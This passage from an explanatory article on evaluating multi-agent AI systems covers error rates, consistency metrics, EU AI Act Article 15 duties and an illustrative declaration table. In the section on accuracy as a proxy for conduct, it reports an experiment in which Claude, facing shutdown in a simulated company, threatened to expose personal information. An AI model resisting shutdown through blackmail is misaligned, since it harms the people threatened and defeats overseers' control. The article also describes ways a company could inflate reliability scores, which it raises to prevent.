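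Shared tasks may have the opposite effect on the company's 0.12, because the calculation subtracts failure rates instead of multiplying scores. In an extreme case with 400 shared tasks, exactly one component fails on each of 92 tasks, and the system fails on those 92 and on 48 others. The only uncertainty is then in the share of tasks where the system fails but no component does, so the interval shrinks to between 0.088 and 0.152, about half its former width.

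A paired bootstrap handles both cases. The evaluator draws 400 tasks at random from the 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates every rate and the unexplained remainder from that draw. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

### Equal averages and unequal consistency

An average also doesn't show whether the system fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose two systems each succeed in 65% of runs. One always succeeds on 65% of the tasks and never on the rest, so its users can learn which requests to give to a person. The other has a 65% chance of succeeding on every task. If a user sends it the same request twice, it succeeds once and fails once about 46% of the time.

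*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this difference with outcome consistency. For T tasks, with p̂ₜ the share of successful runs on task t,

$$\text{outcome consistency}=\frac{(2\hat p_1-1)^2+(2\hat p_2-1)^2+\cdots+(2\hat p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

The first system scores 1. The second scores (2 × 0.65 − 1)² = 0.09, if the evaluator runs each task often enough. With only five runs per task, chance makes the results look more uniform than they are, and the second system would score about 0.27 on average. Evaluators therefore have to report the number of runs per task with the score.

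The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and the quality of the models' confidence estimates, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose. The researchers tested only one software setup per benchmark, so other setups might be more consistent.

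Consistency has to be reported alongside the average, not instead of it, because a system that fails every time also gets a consistency score of 1. The average itself depends on which run the evaluator reports. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which CHAI's framework cites, found that single-run success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to declare levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the article's main provisions. Under these, a provider must also design the system to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, particularly those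 that arise from its interaction with people or other systems.

Article 15 mentions neither delegation fidelity nor the compositional error rate, and it sets no numerical level for accuracy. A success rate fits the duty to declare accuracy when the task has a right answer. The compositional error rate fits better with the duty of resilience, which requires technical and organisational measures but no declared figure. A provider could publish the rate as supporting evidence, though whether a regulator would accept it is unclear.

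The sales system would probably not be high-risk, because the category covers certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as employment and education. A similar team of agents that ranked job applicants would be covered. Amendments adopted in June 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as industrial machinery.

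The technical standard that should supply the details, prEN 18229-2, was still a confidential working draft in early 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for completing the standards. No public draft seems to have appeared by early October, so nobody outside the drafting process can tell whether it will cover failures between agents. A supporting standard on performance measurement, ISO/IEC 4213, covers classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, which differ considerably from delegated work.

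Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to accuracy. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, providers should choose metrics based on the system's purpose and risks, and document the choice. They should also check statistical assumptions, including whether the data are independent, and attach a measure of uncertainty to the system's outputs. This guidance allows providers to use the two measures but doesn't require either.

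### Is accuracy a good proxy for conduct?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy and consistency are a poor fit for agents, because accuracy requires a clear standard of correctness and many agent tasks lack one. They consider robustness a better fit but hard to achieve in practice.

Their examples also show that an agent's conduct can matter more than its competence. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude ran an office vending machine. It found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. In another, Claude worked in a simulated company, learned that management planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless management cancelled the shutdown. Claude had understood its assigned goal, so a test of whether it pursued the right goal would have missed the problem.

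The objection is strongest for open-ended work. A sales total, by contrast, is either right or wrong, and its users reasonably want to know how often it is right. Delegation fidelity addresses part of the objection because it includes limits on how an agent may work, but it covers only the limits that somebody thought to list, and few specifications would include a rule against blackmail. A declaration therefore also needs a general rule against serious harm and a person who reads some of the traces.

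### When no provider sees the whole system

The company may buy its retrieval agent from one provider and its writing agent from another. Each provider can declare an accurate figure for its own product, but neither can test the combination. Nugteren argues that the AI Act assumes each provider can assess the risks within its own control, and that this assumption fails when agents from different providers interact. The Act requires providers to analyse interactions after a system goes on sale, but it gives them no mechanism for sharing what they find.

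She therefore wants the Commission to require tests of how agents interact wherever multi-agent use is foreseeable, including in test environments shared by several providers. Nobody could test an agent with every possible partner, so the tests would cover typical situations such as conflicting instructions. Model providers would have to state where they had done no multi-agent testing. The companies that build and operate the combined system would be mainly responsible for testing it, because they can see how it is used.

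That division of work is sensible, and the statement about missing tests would take little effort to provide. Some of the evidence for the wider proposal is less direct. Nugteren cites an experiment in which two models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when they worked together and in under 3% when they worked separately. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, the source of these figures, is about deliberate misuse, not accidental handoff failures. The experiment supports testing combinations of models but doesn't show how often ordinary delegation fails.

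### What the health-care framework offers

CHAI's framework is one of the few practical guides with entries for multi-agent systems. Its milestone achievement rate is the share of predefined intermediate goals that the agents reach together. If the sales system's milestones are correct figures, a correct conversion and a finished summary, a run that reaches two of them scores 67%. The score shows how far the run got but doesn't distinguish a component failure from an interaction failure.

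A second metric, cumulative risk exposure, adds up the expected risk from every agent at every step. It suits a hospital worried about many small risks, but someone first has to estimate each one. The framework also has separate metrics for choosing tools, calling them correctly, executing the calls, and completing tasks without breaking any policy.

None of these metrics has a universal pass mark. CHAI describes its benchmark values as reference points and advises each organisation to set thresholds against a local baseline. For several metrics, it notes that the cited research does not support a threshold such as 80% or 90%. A hospital can't copy a limit for the compositional error rate from CHAI, and there is currently no good basis for setting one.

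### How a company could improve its figures without improving its system

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that optimising reliability scores can create a false sense of security. The risk is especially high for delegation fidelity and the compositional error rate, because the company that declares them also writes the briefs and decides what counts as a component.

The simplest way for an orchestrator to raise fidelity is to write easy briefs. If it asks only for figures in euros, a retrieval agent that returns euros has met one requirement out of one. The same work might meet only one of five requirements in the specification. An orchestrator can also raise the average by adding trivial handoffs. If 40 difficult handoffs average 0.6, adding 60 that score 1 raises the average to 0.84. Evaluators can prevent both kinds of inflation by scoring the finished work against the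 original request.

A narrow specification is harder to detect because it also changes the end-to-end score. If the company deletes "net of returns" from its list, an agent that reports gross sales scores 4/4 instead of 4/5. If the grading rule changes too, the run also counts as a success. Someone who represents the users should therefore write the specification, and the company should publish any changes between versions.

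Counting several agents as one component can hide the failures that arise between them. Suppose all 12 points of unexplained failure arise between the analysis and writing agents, and no failures overlap. If the company declares these two agents a single component, that component fails in 10 + 8 + 12 = 30% of runs. Adding the retrieval agent's 5% gives 35%, the system's full failure rate, so no failure is left unexplained even though the agents haven't changed.

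Nugteren reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked modules that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a provider can't escape the rules by splitting the system up. The guidelines don't determine where the component boundaries inside that system should be, so a company should publish its list of components and keep it fixed when comparing versions. Any declaration should give the overall failure rate first, since redrawing boundaries can't change it.

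### A declaration for the sales system

The table shows what the company could publish. Like the failure rates, the figures for fidelity, violations and consistency are invented for illustration.

| Item | Declared value (95% interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Requests for quarterly sales summaries | Random samples from last year's requests, with the selection rule published |
| System version | Release of 1 October 2026 | Models, prompts, tools, documentation and settings all listed |
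| Success rate | 65% (60–70%) | 260 of 400 runs; right dollar total and no hard limit broken; transfers to a person count as failures |
| Retrieval agent's failure rate | 5% (3–7%) | 400 separate runs on correct inputs |
| Analysis agent's failure rate, including the currency tool | 10% (7–13%) | 400 separate runs on correct inputs |
| Writing agent's failure rate | 8% (5–11%) | 400 separate runs on correct inputs |
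| Failures these agents can't explain | At least 12 points (5.5–18.5) | System failure rate minus the sum of the three agents' rates |
| Compositional error rate | Not established | Orchestrator not tested separately; no component results for each system run |
| Delegation fidelity of the retrieval work | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 400 handoffs scored against all five requirements, equally weighted; 0 if a hard limit is broken |
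| Runs that break a hard limit | 1.5% (0.7–3.2%) | 6 of 400 runs; access log checked every time |
| Outcome consistency | 0.45 (0.35–0.55) | 50 further tasks, ten runs each |

The 12 points can't be entered as the compositional error rate, because some of them may come from the untested orchestrator or from inputs in use being harder than the test inputs.
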